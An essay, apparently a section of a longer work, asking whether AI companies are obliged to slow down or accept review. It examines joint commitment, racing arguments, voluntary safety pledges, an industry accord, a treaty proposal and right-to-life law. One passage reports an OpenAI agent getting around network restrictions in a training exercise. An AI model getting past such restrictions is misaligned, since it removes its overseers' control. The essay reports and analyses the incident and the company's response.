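### Walking together

In *Walking Together* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert considers two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead, the other is entitled to complain, and neither may turn off down a side road without the other's agreement. Two strangers who happen to be walking side by side to the same shop share a destination, but neither is entitled to complain if the other speeds up.

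Gilbert explains the difference by joint commitment. Each person openly shows that they are ready to commit, together with the other, to pursuing the goal as one body. Once both have done so, neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each owes it to the other to do their part. She doesn't regard this as a moral obligation. In her sense, bank robbers can owe it to each other to turn up for a robbery, even though it would be morally wrong for any of them to take part.

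Michael Bratman thinks people can share an intention without owing each other anything. His *Shared Intention* (1993) says that two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, through plans that fit together, and this is common knowledge between them. Their plans don't fit if one insists on painting it all red and the other all blue. Two singers could share an intention to perform a duet without being obligated to each other, if each had warned that she might stop whenever she liked. Bratman accepts that people who share an intention usually do have duties to each other, but he thinks these come from the assurances they have given and from ordinary moral principles about keeping them.

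Human survival isn't a joint goal of humanity on either account. Most people have never told the rest of the world that they are ready to pursue it together, and their plans for it conflict. The AI companies come closer, because after the exchange in September Altman, Amodei and Musk each knew that the others favoured a slower pace. But agreeing that "we" need to slow down isn't committing to do it together. If Altman had sped up the next day, Amodei could have called him a hypocrite, but couldn't have accused him of breaking a joint commitment. Altman's promise about evaluators was firmer, but it was a separate promise to do the same thing, as when two neighbours each decide to give up smoking.

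Bratman's account also requires plans that fit together. A company's plan to save humanity by winning the race works only if its rivals lose. In Bratman's example, a man intends that you and he go to New York together, and he intends to do this by throwing you into the boot of his car. You might both want to go to New York, but you aren't going there together in Bratman's sense.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

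In the two-developer example, a developer that waits alone does badly for itself but cuts the risk to the world from 20% to 10%. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that pausing alone could leave the world *less* safe. Musk has used a milder version. Scher and colleagues note he has indicated that he joined the race because he believes superintelligence would happen without him. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* goes through a list of complaints about Anthropic by the critic Nathan Calvin, which includes the remark "you can't do safety from second place".

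Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to win the race. When both hurry, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one wins and 30% if the careless one does, an average of 20%. If the careful developer drops out and the other keeps hurrying, the risk rises to 30%, and the argument for staying in the race is right. But a careless developer without a close rival might take more time. If that brought its risk below 20%, everyone would be safer with the careful developer out of the race. The argument therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from who builds the system and how much comes from hurrying.

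In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by trying to lead on safety while racing to superintelligence itself. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also thinks a company can pull others towards better practices without being in the lead, though less strongly. This view is hard to reconcile with the remark about second place.

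The argument is stronger in its claim that one company could gain little time by pausing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A single American company that paused would gain less time, because its American rivals are already close.

The argument is weaker on who is "worse", since every company can say this about the others and at most one of them can be the most careful. If they all act on it, they create the race that each gives as its excuse. They also have strong incentives to believe it. An earlier essay by Amodei presented pushing ahead as the only option, and Häggström's reply suspects him of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. Outsiders can't check his motives, but Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so it also has financial interests to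 consider.

Even if a worse developer would take over, it doesn't follow that taking part is permissible. In an example from Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in a laboratory that makes chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. A consequentialist would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. George can also do the job slowly, whereas an AI developer in a race has to work about as fast as the rivals it hopes to improve on.

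The argument also stops applying once everyone else is willing to wait. A developer that cared only about survival and accepted the argument would race against a careless rival but wait if its rival waited, because a 2% risk is better than 10%. So it would have good reason to support a rule that applied to everyone. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation, including risk assessments and limits on the speed of progress. Calvin complains, though, that a draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI.

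Being in a race doesn't excuse a company for doing nothing in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two waits shows roughly how much extra caution Anthropic thinks it would be unwise to take alone.

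### What a voluntary promise binds a company to

A company that promises to wait has a reason to do so that it didn't have before, even if racing would still benefit it. But a promise normally gives somebody else a claim, and only that person can release the promiser. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". A company that can rewrite its published safety policy whenever it likes is in much the same position.

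People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise in February. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer admits that readers could easily think the company had bound itself "to the mast", and holds Anthropic responsible for that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought it would be strange if an earlier statement that developers would delay when necessary had meant "unless others aren't delaying". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

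The warning about revisions makes it hard to say that Anthropic promised to pause unconditionally. But people can have a complaint without a promise. Scanlon thinks that if you knowingly let others rely on what you will do, you owe them at least a timely warning before you change course. Anthropic's employees probably have the best claim of this kind, since Amodei writes that many of them joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Someone who turned down another job because of the commitment to pause could fairly feel misled. A farmer in Kenya who had never heard of the policy would have no such complaint, although a catastrophe would kill him too.

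The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a more public pledge. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

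Gilbert might question the accord's subtitle. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Each must monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The signatories also agree to meet and set standards, which they can only do together, but none commits to slowing down if the others do.

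The Accord gives outside auditors a much smaller role than the review requirement gives reviewers. The auditors assess whether a company's controls work as the company intends, but release doesn't depend on what they find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is harsh, since the Accord does include outside auditors, but it's right that the companies make the decisions.

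CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December. They "committed" to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but they only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by the end of December will therefore have broken its word, while one whose committee meets in February may only have missed a target.

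It is less clear who could make that complaint. If the companies made their promise to the Trump administration, the administration can release them from it. If they made it to each other, as Gilbert's account suggests for any joint part of it, they can all agree to drop it, which leaves everyone else poorly protected. The text mentions building trust with customers and the public, so perhaps the promise is to the public. But then no one has clear authority to release the companies, and ordinary citizens can hold them to it only by complaining.

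OpenAI actually paused work, rather than promising to, after an AI agent got around the network restrictions in a training exercise on 20 September. It stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more adversarial testing. It lifted the pause on 1 October.

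OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The danger came from a gap in its own controls, which was worth closing whatever Anthropic or Google did. "Stopping alone achieves little" is therefore a poor excuse for leaving any risk that a company can fix by itself. But OpenAI set the condition for restarting and judged for itself when it had met it. Having paused voluntarily once doesn't oblige the company to pause next time.

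### A treaty between states

A rule that companies can't cancel has to come from outside them, most obviously from governments. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from developing superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think might take decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover some training runs smaller than those already completed. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of those chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

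In the two-developer example, inspections would show each side whether the other was racing, and sanctions would make racing less attractive. The parties wouldn't need a common goal either. Scher and colleagues expect some to support a halt because they fear mass unemployment or war, even if they don't worry about losing control of AI. A state that signs a treaty has to keep it whatever its reasons for signing, so its duty would hold despite disagreements that would undermine an appeal to survival.

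The main difficulty is getting anyone to sign. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, and governments are in the same race as the companies, since each government would like the other to stop first. The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline is a much smaller commitment than letting inspectors into each other's data centres. For countries that refuse to join, the proposal relies on sanctions and, if necessary, on disrupting their projects. As Hart saw, coercing those who won't cooperate is possible only when enough others already do. Coercion might stop a country that never agreed to the treaty from building superintelligence, but it wouldn't show that the country had a duty to comply.

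### The right to life

States may not need a new treaty if they already have the duty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges them to regulate AI now. In outline:

1. The right to life requires states to take active steps to protect people's lives, as well as not to kill them.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states shouldn't put off preventing serious and irreversible harm just because scientists aren't certain that it will happen.
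3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies to the duty to protect life.
4. AI might cause human extinction, so states must regulate it to reduce that risk.

A government would have this duty even if its ministers wanted machines to replace them. Uncertainty about the danger from AI also weakens this argument less than it weakens Hart's, because this argument doesn't depend on the danger being a truism. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and say that most experts who warn of the danger don't claim it is probable.

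The third step is the hardest to defend. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has long treated precaution as an approach to policy rather than a binding principle of law. Precaution can also count against delay. If Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, a government that holds it back may be failing to protect the lives of people who are already ill.

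Even if all four steps succeed, they show only that states have a duty to do something about the risk. A government could try to meet that duty with security standards or limits on computing power instead of outside review. The duty would bind developers only through laws that states pass, so a developer in a country that ignored its obligations could keep releasing models without breaking any law.

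AI companies' shared goal of survival wouldn't by itself bind any of them to the review requirement. A company would have a duty to accept review if it had promised others to do so, or if a state with authority over it had required review by law, whether under a treaty, to protect the right to life or for some other reason. The duty would end if those who received the promise released the company from it, or if the state repealed the law.
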